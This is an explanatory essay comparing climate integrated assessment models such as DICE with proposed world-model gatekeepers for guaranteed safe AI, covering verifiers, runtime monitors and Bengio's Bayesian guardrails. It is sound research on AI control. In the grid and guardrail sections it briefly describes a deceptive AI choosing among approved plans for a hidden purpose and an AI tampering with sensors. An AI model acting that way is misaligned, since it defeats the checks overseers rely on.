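# Whole-world consequence models as safety instruments, and what integrated assessment of climate change teaches about them

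## What is a whole-world consequence model?

A whole-world consequence model traces the physical and social effects of an action widely enough to judge whether the action is acceptable. Governments, regulators and companies can use one when they have to decide in advance whether to permit an action that could affect the whole world. Climate economists have built models of this breadth since around 1990 and call them integrated assessment models (IAMs). An IAM combines the economy, greenhouse gas emissions, the climate and the damage from warming in one calculation. US regulators have used the results to weigh the costs and benefits of new rules.

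Some AI safety researchers want to use a comparable model to check that powerful AI is safe before it can affect the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of dangerous systems should have to show, with a quantitative guarantee, that the system meets a stated safety requirement. The guarantee holds only relative to a "world model", a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The proposal therefore depends largely on whether anyone can build a world model accurate enough for this purpose, and for which decisions.

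### Three approval decisions

The narrowest decision concerns one action or plan. For example, an AI agent proposes to send a command to a power station or order a set of chemicals, and a gatekeeper (a system or body that the AI's outputs must pass through before they take effect) allows or blocks the proposal. The model is given the proposal and has to predict what would follow, which can still be difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a given molecule is toxic to people, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells. A long plan is harder to predict than a single command because each step changes the conditions for the next and other people react along the way.

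A regulator might instead approve an AI for all its work in one domain. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, started a programme along these lines, and ARIA (2024) gave balancing electricity grids and optimising clinical trials as examples. With no list of actions to check, the model must cover any situation the AI could plausibly meet in that domain, over months or years, while the people around it adapt. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely. That record may no longer predict its safety if human drivers grow used to such cars and start driving more aggressively near them. However, the model can leave out most of the world outside the domain. Ammann's May 2026 restatement of the programme, in *Safeguarded AI*, keeps applications of this sort and adds supply chains, although Ammann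 now thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely.

Training or releasing a general-purpose AI model is the broadest of the three decisions. Millions of people may use the system, many of them for purposes the developer never considered. A consequence model would have to predict what the system can do (or, before training, what it will be able to do), who will use it for what, how defenders, competitors and governments will respond, and how much total harm will result. It would also have to compare this outcome with what would happen without the release, since a rival might release something similar a few months later.

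Developers have mostly based release decisions on testing, including red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues object that testing finds particular failures without putting a bound on the ones it missed. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of release. Dalrymple and colleagues would prefer society to mandate a level of safety, for instance as a curve giving the tolerable yearly frequency of harmful events of each size. Checking a release against such a curve means estimating those frequencies for society as a whole, and even a very accurate model of a single system, such as an electricity grid, would be little help with that.

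### How DICE gets from an economy to a damage estimate

Climate modellers face a problem about as broad as the release decision, and their simplest models are small enough to follow equation by equation. The most widely used of these is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy. The economist William Nordhaus developed it and has revised it several times, most recently with Lint Barrage. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the 2023 version, and the working paper of the same title (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023) lists the parameter values. The model runs in five-year steps, each of which repeats the same chain of calculations.

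It begins with economic output, Q:

Q = (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

K is the stock of capital, L the population, and A productivity, whose growth the modellers fix in advance. Ω is the share of output that climate damage destroys. Λ is the share that society spends on cutting emissions.

Output produces emissions of carbon dioxide, E:

E = (σ × Y + N) × (1 − μ)

Y is output, σ is the carbon dioxide released per unit of output, and N is emissions from land use. Policy determines μ, the share of emissions that society prevents, which Barrage and Nordhaus estimate at about 5% under current policy. The cost of prevention rises faster than μ. In 2020 it was 0.109 × μ^2.6 of output, so preventing half of all emissions would have cost about 1.8% of output and preventing all of them about 11%. The coefficient 0.109 falls over time as technology improves.

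Emissions then raise the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. DICE divides each year's emissions among four notional reservoirs that drain at different speeds, and adds up what is left in them to get M, the carbon in the atmosphere. The reservoirs drain more slowly as total past emissions grow, because oceans and forests then absorb a smaller share of the carbon.

More carbon means more trapped heat, F:

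F = 3.93 × log2(M / 588) + F(other gases)

The 588 is the pre-industrial quantity of carbon in the atmosphere, in billions of tonnes, and each doubling of atmospheric carbon adds 3.93 watts per square metre. The temperature T has a fast response, with a time constant of about four years, and a slow response from the deep ocean, with a time constant of 236 years. Once both responses are complete, a doubling of carbon dioxide causes 3.0 °C of warming, which climate scientists call the climate sensitivity.

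Warming becomes economic loss through the damage function:

Ω = 0.003467 × T²

At 3 °C the loss is 3.1% of output, and at 4.5 °C it is 7.0%. Almost everyone who disputes the results of IAMs disputes this equation, and Barrage and Nordhaus themselves consider it one of the hardest parts of the subject. The loss feeds back into the first equation, so people have less to consume and invest.

The last step adds up human welfare, W, over all periods:

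W = sum of L × U(c) × Π, where U(c) = c^(1 − φ) / (1 − φ)

Here c is consumption per person. The parameter φ sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and Π is a discount factor that gives later periods less weight.

A modeller can use the finished chain in two ways. In policy evaluation, the modeller fixes a policy and calculates its consequences. In policy optimisation, an algorithm searches for the path of emission cuts that maximises W. If the policies of 2023 continue indefinitely, Barrage and Nordhaus project 3.6 °C of warming in 2100 and a loss of 4.4% of that year's output. Their optimal path gives 2.6 °C and a loss of 2.3%, and the gain over current policy is worth about $120 trillion today.

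In DICE, the climate affects society only through the single number T. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that the model therefore omits harm that depends on how fast the temperature changes, and captures only indirectly the harm that builds up under prolonged warmth, such as damage from rising seas. They defend the simplification by arguing that a small model shows long-run trade-offs clearly. The model also runs fast (eleven scenarios of 500 years took twelve seconds on a good 2021 computer), and an outsider can find every assumption in it, which matters a great deal if the model will be used to support a contested decision.

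### Benefit-cost models and detailed process models

Two other models, PAGE (Policy Analysis for the Greenhouse Effect) and FUND (Climate Framework for Uncertainty, Negotiation and Distribution), have the same overall structure as DICE. All three are benefit-cost IAMs, which express climate damage in money so that a user can compare it with the cost of preventing it. Mastrandrea's *Calculating the Benefits of Climate Policy* compares the versions in use around 2009.

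| Model | Long-run warming from doubled CO₂ | How it represents damage | Usual treatment of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE-2007 | 3 °C | One global equation | One best value for each input |
| PAGE2002 | Between 1.5 and 5 °C, mean 3 °C | By region: economic, non-economic and abrupt changes | Probability distributions |
| FUND3.5 | Most likely 2.5 °C, mean 2.85 °C | By region and sector, including farming, health, storms and sea level | Mostly best values, some distributions |

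These differences change the models' results. Temperature rises more slowly in FUND than in the complex climate models that Mastrandrea used as a benchmark, so FUND projects later and smaller damages. Unlike DICE, FUND also models how vulnerability changes with development. As countries grow richer, better health care reduces deaths from some infectious diseases, while people place more value on damaged ecosystems.

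Weyant (2017), in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*, distinguishes highly aggregated models of this kind from detailed process IAMs, which examine some impacts and ways of cutting emissions but don't necessarily combine every impact into one figure. The IAMC, the consortium of research groups that build these models, describes energy and land use as their main subject in its reference page *Integrated assessment models*. The models can be very large, and Nordhaus (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change*, mentions some with as many as half a million variables.

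The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for the United Nations, relies on detailed process models for emission pathways and collected more than 3,000 pathways for its sixth assessment. Typically, the modeller sets a temperature limit, or the amount of carbon dioxide compatible with it, and uses the model to find the cheapest way to stay within it. The IPCC's *Mitigation pathways compatible with long-term goals* warns that scenarios "are not predictions or forecasts".

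The two families of model inform an approval decision in different ways. A benefit-cost model weighs all the consequences, so its output bears directly on how much warming to accept. Governments using a detailed process model choose the limit by other means, then use the model to find ways to stay within it. The AI proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues is closer to the second arrangement, since they want collective deliberation to settle which risks are acceptable before any calculation begins. It still needs the breadth of a benefit-cost model, because someone has to predict whether an AI's effects would exceed those acceptable risks.

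### A worked example: the cost of one tonne

The number governments most often take from a benefit-cost IAM is the social cost of carbon (SCC), the present value of the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. To calculate present value, the modeller discounts future losses, so a loss of X dollars in t years counts today as X / (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate. A $100 loss a century from now counts as about $14 at a rate of 2%, and as 76 cents at 5%. A constant yearly loss that continues for ever has a present value equal to the yearly loss divided by r.

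Much of the disagreement over climate policy is about the discount rate, r. Economists give two reasons for discounting. One is a plain preference for welfare now over welfare later, written as ρ. The other is growth, because an extra dollar will matter less to people in 2100 if they are richer. Together these give roughly r = ρ + φ × g, where g is the yearly growth of consumption per person and φ measures how quickly an extra dollar matters less as people get richer. The working paper by Barrage and Nordhaus set ρ at 1% and φ at 1.5, so growth of 1.9% gives a rate of 3.9%, the average they report for 2020 to 2100. The version published in 2024 also adjusts the rate for uncertainty about growth and for the riskiness of climate investments.

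A rough SCC needs only a few lines of arithmetic. The IPCC finds a nearly straight-line relation between all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted and the warming it causes, with a best estimate of 0.45 °C for each 1,000 billion tonnes. One tonne therefore warms the planet by about 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ °C. Suppose that the world is already 2 °C warmer than before industry. The slope of the DICE damage function at that point is 2 × 0.003467 × 2, or about 0.0139, so a further degree would cost output at a rate of 1.39%. Suppose also that world output is $200 trillion a year. Then the extra tonne costs

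4.5 × 10⁻¹³ × 0.0139 × $200 trillion = about $1.25 a year.

If that loss continues for ever, it is worth about $62 today at a 2% discount rate and $25 at 5%.

The inputs to this calculation vary in quality. The IPCC's likely range for the warming is 0.27 to 0.63 °C, which alone could put the 2% figure anywhere between $37 and $87. The damage coefficient comes from DICE-2023. Barrage and Nordhaus describe $120 trillion as slightly less than one year's world output, so the example's $200 trillion is a level of output from some decades ahead.

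DICE-2023 gives higher values than the example for a tonne emitted in 2020: $176 at a constant 2% and $32 at 5%, in 2019 dollars. (Its main estimate, with a discount rate that starts near 4.5% and declines, is $66.) Most of the gap at 2% arises because the example keeps the yearly loss constant. In DICE the economy keeps growing and the temperature keeps rising, so the same tonne does more damage each decade. If the yearly loss in the example grew by only 1% a year, the sum would be $1.25 divided by r − 0.01, which is $125 at the 2% rate and $31 at 5%. With growth of 2% and a discount rate of 2%, the sum would be infinite. A low discount rate makes the answer depend heavily on the distant future, for which there is the least evidence. The example also assumes that the warming arrives at once and that a dollar is equally valuable to rich and poor, and it leaves out all uncertainty, so its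 closeness to DICE at 5% is partly luck.

Another model, GIVE, which Barrage and Nordhaus compare with DICE-2023, produced a mean social cost of CO2 of $185 per tonne at a near-term discount rate of 2%, in 2020 dollars, with a range from $44 to $413. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* compares this with the $51 that the US government was then using. Agencies multiply such a figure by the tonnes of emissions a rule would prevent. A rule that prevents a million tonnes is credited with $62 million in benefits at the example's lower discount rate and $25 million at the higher one, so if it costs $40 million, it passes at the lower rate and fails at the higher one. Mastrandrea mentions a US Department of Energy efficiency rule for drinks vending machines among the early cases. By 2017, according to Nordhaus, the US Environmental Protection Agency put the benefits of regulations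 using the SCC at more than $1 trillion.

### Kinds of uncertainty

Modellers usually handle uncertain inputs with Monte Carlo simulation. They give each uncertain input a probability distribution, then run the model thousands of times, drawing a new value for each input every time. The results form a distribution, from which the modeller can read an average or the chance of a very bad outcome. In PAGE2002, for example, each run drew a climate sensitivity from a triangular distribution that peaked at 2.5 °C.

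The average result of many runs can differ from the result of one run with average inputs. If warming will be either 1 °C or 3 °C with equal chance, expected damage under the DICE equation is 1.73% of output, whereas damage at the average of 2 °C is 1.39%. The expected damage is higher because the equation squares the temperature, which gives the hotter case more weight. When Nordhaus let five inputs vary in the 2016 version of DICE, the mean social cost of carbon (SCC) was about 15% above the best-guess value.

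A simulation shows only how the uncertainty the modeller has put in affects the results. It will not reveal model error, the possibility that the model's structure is wrong. For instance, damage might rise with the cube of temperature when the model assumes otherwise. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, goes further, arguing that drawing arbitrary parameters for an arbitrary equation teaches us nothing. He accepts IAMs as teaching devices but not as a source of numbers for policy.

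This disagreement reflects two ideas of uncertainty. Under Bayesian uncertainty, an analyst expresses ignorance as a probability and revises it as evidence comes in. The IPCC's range for warming per tonne fits reasonably well, since physics and measurement both constrain it. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, the analyst cannot defend any single probability. How a government would react to a rival's new AI system is a likely example.

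The distinction affects what gets approved. Suppose a gatekeeper blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of serious harm. If an analyst puts the chance at 0.5%, the action goes through, but if the analyst can defend only a range from 0.1% to 5%, a cautious rule will block it. Dalrymple and colleagues favour that kind of caution for human behaviour. Their model would specify a set of things each person might do, without probabilities, and the AI would have to meet its safety requirement against every one of them. The drawback is that a large enough set will contain, for almost any action, some reaction that makes it look dangerous. Ammann wants the British programme's modelling language to represent both kinds of uncertainty. Climate modellers have not settled the matter either. *Assessing socioeconomic risks of climate change through integrated modelling* (Chang, Mi and colleagues, 2026)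 still lists the treatment of uncertainty among the field's critical problems, along with putting a money value on damage.

### Why climate models are a useful comparison for AI

An integrated assessment model and a model for approving AI both have to link a technical system to a social one, and errors in the social part can outweigh precision elsewhere. Nordhaus reviewed 25 years of revisions to his DICE model and found that the large ones came mainly from the economics, above all from output, damages and the social cost of carbon, while the environmental parts changed much less. An AI model would depend even more on its social part, because what people do with a system largely determines the harm it causes.

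Both kinds of model also have to describe conditions that nobody has observed. Most studies of climate damage stop at about 3 °C of warming, and Barrage and Nordhaus advise against relying on their damage function above 4 °C. A model used to approve an AI more capable than any before it would be in a similar position, although climate modellers can at least say how many degrees they are beyond the evidence.

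In both cases the decision is hard to reverse. The IPCC expects that sea level would take centuries to millennia to reverse course even with large-scale removal of carbon dioxide from the air. A developer who publishes the weights of an AI model, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies. Regulators therefore have to make much of their judgement before they have the evidence, whereas they could try something and watch the results if mistakes were easy to correct.

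The comparison with climate has limits. Climate modellers have a measured quantity linking emissions to warming, 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, and no one has found a comparable constant that links an AI's capabilities to harm. The SCC also prices just one more tonne on top of the roughly 2.4 trillion that people emitted between 1850 and 2019, so modellers need only the slope of the damage function. Releasing a new AI system can be a large step, with no earlier steps of the same kind from which to measure a slope.

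## How would such a model approve or refuse an AI's actions?

The proposal for guaranteed safe AI combines the world model with a safety specification and a verifier. The specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and the verifier uses the world model to check whether the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification. The AI's outputs have to pass through all three components before they affect the world. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that aircraft and nuclear power plants already have to pass very strict safety certification.

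Part of the case for this method comes from the history of engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but once engineers had a better theory of structures, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. The method also works on an AI that nobody understands, because the verifier only has to judge what the AI proposes. Describing the world can be much easier than describing a skilled actor in it, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays it well. Developers could reuse a world model and specification for each new AI, which reduces the work of checking it. Governments that distrust each other could inspect the same proof, much as they verify compliance with nuclear treaties.

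### What counts as a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues set three conditions in their Definition 3.1. The specification must encode society's criteria for risk. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and overestimate the range of those effects where feasible.

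In the formal version, the world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next:

m(state, action) = {p₁, p₂, p₃, ...}

Returning a set of distributions instead of just one lets the model express Knightian uncertainty, where no single distribution is defensible, as well as ordinary probability. The specification then assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of a world model and a policy (the AI's rule for choosing actions). That number might be the highest probability of a blackout under any distribution in the set. The verifier calculates or bounds the number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

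Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and want level 8 or above. They consider ad hoc testing (level 1) and automated red-teaming (level 4) too weak. At level 8, the tester knows how much of the space of possible cases remains unchecked. A level 9 verifier gives a sound bound, meaning the true probability of failure is never higher than the stated one. At level 10, the proof is also short enough for people to read. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one.

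The condition about relevant effects is harder to meet, and how hard depends on the specification. If a specification concerns only a reactor's temperature, the world model can ignore almost everything outside the plant. A specification that forbids harm to people requires the model to cover anything that might hurt them.

### A half-hour plan for an electricity grid

Grid balancing is a favourable case. Supply has to match demand at every moment, and engineers understand the physics well. Suppose that an AI proposes a plan for the next half hour. (The figures here are invented, but the steps follow the proposal.)

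According to the world model, demand will be between 30 and 31 gigawatts (GW) and wind farms will supply between 4 and 6 GW, so other sources must supply between 24 and 27 GW. The model gives no probabilities within these ranges. If they are wide enough to contain whatever happens, the model is a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) gives the example of a model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees. Such a prediction can be accurate without being exact, and a safety guarantee mainly needs accuracy.

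The AI's plan schedules 25 GW from other sources, with reserves that can add 2.2 GW or take away 1.1 GW, so it covers anything from 23.9 to 27.2 GW and the verifier finds no shortfall. With only 1.5 GW of upward reserve, the plan would cover at most 26.5 GW, and the verifier would refuse it even if the grid's operators thought demand above that was unlikely.

Engineers have records of equipment failures, so the model can use probabilities for those. Suppose a 1 GW power station fails in any half hour with a probability of at most 1 in 5,000. Without it, the plan covers only 26.2 GW. Customers would lose power only if the station failed when demand and wind were also unfavourable. The model has no probabilities for demand and wind, so the verifier assumes the worst case for both and calculates that the chance of a shortfall is at most 0.02%. The plan passes if the specification allows 0.05%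 and fails if it allows only 0.01%. The true chance is probably lower than 0.02%, so a strict regulator will sometimes refuse a safe plan.

Many plans may meet the specification, and a deceptive AI could choose among them for a hidden purpose. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is unique. An operator might make it unique by asking for the single cheapest plan that meets the specification. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information.

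After approval, a runtime monitor compares measurements with the model. If demand reaches 31.4 GW, the guarantee no longer applies, even if nothing has gone wrong. A simpler backup controller then takes over and brings the system to a safe state, because operators cannot simply switch off a grid's controller, just as they could not switch off a self-driving car's controller at speed. The approval also expires after half an hour, and the AI needs a new one to continue.

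A dependable backup reduces what the verifier has to prove. In the black-box simplex architecture, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still rescue the system over the next couple of steps. Ammann's 2026 programme thesis describes certifying the main controller, monitor and backup as a single system.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, objected in a comment on Ammann's reply that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. That is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed". The proof covers the modelled grid, and operators need the monitor because the real grid may differ. But a monitor can detect only differences that affect what it measures, and detection helps only if operators still have time to act.

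### How good does the world model have to be?

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | What people can check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data and the AI's design | Nothing separate from the AI |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its predictions |
| 2 | A machine-learned system that generates causal models | Whether it gives enough credence to models that people have written |
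| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Each assumption |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | The proof |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The proof |

Level 0 has no world model because nobody has written down the assumptions about the world, and level 5 has none because the proof needs no such assumptions. Engineers have built models by hand for aircraft controllers and some self-driving systems, where they know or can control the surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could hand-build accurate enough models of human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems, and expect machine learning to supply them. One system can mix levels. Its designers might model the sensors at level 5, but Dalrymple and colleagues concede that they "will not be able to use that rigour for e.g. social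 phenomena".

### A message to ten million households

Suppose the same AI, expecting a shortage, proposes to ask ten million households to use less electricity this evening. The result now depends on how people respond to a message, although the physics of the grid has not changed. Some will turn things off. Others may charge their cars and batteries early in case the power fails, and news reports could lead people who never received the message to respond too.

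Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a model of human behaviour that was both accurate and easy to inspect would itself amount to a generally intelligent AI, and they doubt that anyone can build one. They would therefore check a plan against everything that people might do, without assigning probabilities. If each household might cut its use by 1 kilowatt (kW) or raise it by 2 kW, total demand could fall by 10 GW or rise by 20 GW. No realistic reserve covers that range, so the verifier would refuse the message, even though sending it might be the best way to avoid a blackout.

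A modeller could narrow the range by assuming that individual differences cancel out. If each household's response varied independently by about 1 kW around a known average, the total would typically vary by only about 3 MW, which is trivial for a national grid. But the households have all read the same message and may have seen the same news. If they all deviate from the average in the same direction by 1 kW, the error is 10 GW, roughly three thousand times larger. Ammann accepts that the approach is a poor fit for problems that depend on individuals' actions, unless something like the law of large numbers makes the total predictable. Here, the modeller would have to justify the assumption that households respond independently, and couldn't do so from the physics of the grid.

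The specification also becomes harder to write. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a definition of harm as a starting point. Roughly, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default level of welfare, and a different event would have led to a better one. To apply this to the message, someone has to decide whether the default is an ordinary evening or an evening with a blackout, and predict what would have happened without the message. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that covering all the downstream effects in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

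The operator could instead write a specification that covers only the grid and omits, for example, people injured while using portable generators indoors. The proof might then succeed because it would not have to account for those injuries. A regulator should therefore check what a specification omits before relying on a proof that an AI satisfies it.

### Learning the world model from data

Another way to handle uncertain consequences is to have a machine learn many candidate world models and act cautiously while it is unsure which is right. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, call these models theories and follow the most pessimistic one that remains plausible. If the machine averaged the theories instead, the wrong ones could outweigh the right one. Following the most pessimistic theory of all would be safe, but a single implausible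 theory could then block everything.

Bayes' rule gives each theory a weight proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability it assigned to the observed data. The guardrail ranks the theories by weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound on harm is then

P(harm under the true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm) under any theory kept.

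This holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ if α is smaller than δ × P₀, where P₀ is the weight that the true theory had before any data arrived.

Take three theories about a proposed action:

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 1% |
| C | 5% | 30% |

The weighted average probability of harm is 1.8%. With α at 0.1, the guardrail drops theory C, whose weight is less than a tenth of the total, and the bound is 1%. With α at 0.04, it keeps C and the bound is 30%. A regulator who refuses any action with a bound above 5% would approve this one with α at 0.1 and refuse it with α at 0.04.

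The theorem limits how large α can be, but applying that limit requires knowing a minimum for P₀. If the true theory isn't among the candidates, P₀ is zero and no value of α works. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for data drawn independently from an unchanging source, but an AI that acts on its surroundings will usually change the source. That bound also holds only after "enough" data, and the theorem does not specify how much is enough.

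To test the guardrails, they built a game with ten levers, in which an agent could make up to 25 pulls in total. A hidden pattern of ten ones and zeros determined each lever's average reward, and the reward also varied randomly from pull to pull. If a reward went above a threshold, the machine exploded and the game ended, so the agent's pursuit of reward conflicted with safety. The agent began by treating all 1,024 possible patterns as equally likely, so the true pattern was certainly among those it considered.

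They ran 10,000 games for each setting. A guardrail with unfair access to the true pattern had almost no explosions when it allowed only small risks per pull. When it allowed a 10% risk per pull it had many, since 25 such pulls carry a 93% chance of at least one explosion. The cautious guardrail rarely refused anything when α was near 1, and explosions were frequent. When α was near 0, it refused almost every pull, so the agent was safe but earned little. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average. For 95% confidence in this game, the theorem requires α below 0.05 / 1,024, or about 0.00005, which is far toward the cautious end.

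It is discouraging that the agent could do so little under the settings with a useful guarantee, even in an easy test, a small game where the true theory was among the candidates. Bengio and colleagues list limiting this overcaution first among their open problems. They also need a faster way to estimate the theories' weights, since nobody can compute them exactly for a realistic set of theories.

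More encouragingly, the guardrail can refuse even the first attempt to tamper with sensors if the true theory counts tampering as harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when sensors record harm. The two fit the data equally well until the sensors fail or someone tampers with them, but with a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories.

### Scientist AI

Bengio launched the research organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*). Its central project is Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues had proposed that February in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Scientist AI would be trained to predict events without pursuing goals of its own, then used to screen the actions of other systems. Bengio and colleagues warned that someone could still turn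 the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and feeding it the results.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account so far. Most training text would be presented to the predictor as a claim that someone made, which may be true or false. If a company says its product is safe, for example, the predictor learns that the company said so. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, so the predictor should have no incentive to manipulate anyone.

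When the predictor acts as a guardrail, it estimates the odds of harm if the system gives an output and if it withholds it. If giving the output raises the odds by more than a set factor, the system withholds it and can switch to a safe fallback. Because the test is relative, a tenfold rise in the odds counts the same whether the probability of harm goes from one in a million to one in 100,000 or from 1% to about 9%, so a regulator might want an absolute limit too.

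The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If all possible predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues have not measured either number. They argue that R is small because a predictor could bring about a serious harm only by underestimating risk in a coordinated way across many questions, and that C is small because training never rewards such coordination.

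Even if both arguments hold, the theorem measures safety against the best forecast that the available data support, which may differ from what happens. It does not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. This is a large gap for approval decisions, because an honest predictor might still be badly wrong about how ten million households will respond to a message.

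In *AI Safety* (September 2026), Lu and Bengio give the predictor a more modest role, as one of several checks. Their example is an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and the system compares these estimates with preset limits. Conventional software controls, independent verifiers and human reviewers provide the other checks.

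### Dickson's objections and Ammann's replies

Ammann considers Andrew Dickson's critique one of the two most substantive the proposal has received. Dickson mainly argues that a proof applies to a simplified model and never to the world itself. When NASA landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, formal methods could show that the onboard software would run as designed, but they could not show whether the landing would succeed, or even whether a faulty transistor would stop the computer.

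Ammann agrees that guarantees concern the model, but replies that a sound overapproximation still lets people draw safe conclusions about the world. This is right if the overapproximation is sound, but proving that it is requires facts about the world. Her example is a table-tennis robot, which Google DeepMind trained in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simplification was good enough for the robot to beat most people but, as Ammann notes, it came with no certified limit on its error. The example therefore shows that a rough model can be useful, but doesn't show that anyone can make one sound.

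Dickson also argues that a proof about the physical world would need detailed data on its starting conditions, and that such data will rarely exist. Ammann answers that exact data matter only for exact predictions. She suggests that scientists could show a virus cannot infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting the virus if any pair might let it in. They would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies but wouldn't need to simulate a whole body. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says biological proofs would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the original proposal, defends a narrower plan in the comments on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the synthesis machine would have to be provably unable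 to make any others. This plan looks much more feasible, largely because people on the board would judge the consequences and the proof would cover only the machine.

Dickson's remaining objection is that any guarantees will last only for short periods. Ammann thinks short guarantees can still be valuable, since the verifier can renew them and a backup can take over between renewals. This is a good answer for the grid but a weak one for the message to households, because no backup controller can make people forget what they have read.

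Ammann names electricity grids, supply chains and research processes as good uses, and rules out safe chatbots because language is too open a domain. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the method is feasible, and to the dangers of general AI when asked why it matters. Ammann argues that many narrow applications could still add up to wide protection, especially if they secured power, water and computer systems against attack. That protection may well be worth having, but a regulator could not use these applications to decide whether to allow the release of a general-purpose model.

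### Does every safety strategy need a world model?

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that any strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. If nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that an AI meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any other method.

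Explicit assumptions are useful because people can challenge them. Anyone can find the damage coefficient in the climate model DICE and argue that it should be higher, which is much harder to do with an assumption buried in a neural network. A learned simulator at level 1 leaves most of its assumptions buried. But even a modeller who writes assumptions down can include only the ones they have noticed. If nobody thought of early car charging, it won't appear in the model for a reviewer to question.

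Strategies also differ in how much prediction they require. An operator who forbids the grid AI to contact households doesn't have to predict how households would respond. Someone who tries the message in one small town, where a mistake would be tolerable, needs far less foresight than someone who sends it to the whole country. Dalrymple and colleagues could reply that these precautions rest on small world models of their own, and their definition does allow a model to leave out whatever is irrelevant. The practical question is then how much a decision-maker can shrink the model by restricting the AI, and how much less useful the restrictions would make the AI.

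They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated harmful plans, then accurate world models must be possible. This inference seems hasty, because an AI needs to foresee the results of only one working plan to cause harm, whereas a verifier has to account for everything that might go wrong with every plan it approves.

### What happened to ARIA's programme

The largest practical attempt to build such a system has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the British research funder. It runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

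In November 2025 ARIA stopped the part of the programme that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the needed abilities anyway. He thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have selected no team. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for that work to software tools for writing and checking mathematical models and proofs. Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration, to protect internet connections between parts of critical infrastructure.

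Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out the new plan in May 2026. It concentrates on making society more resilient because, she says, timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The work begins with cybersecurity, where there is already some evidence of success. In an earlier US military research programme, formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter. Power grids and supply chains would follow as the tools improve.

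The thesis also covers climate, epidemics and the wider economy, but under scientific modelling, where Ammann says the goal is "not certified autonomy". The tools would make such models easier to audit and combine for high-stakes decisions. In these fields, she adds, verification may have to check models for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model has no contradictions but can still be wrong about what people will do.

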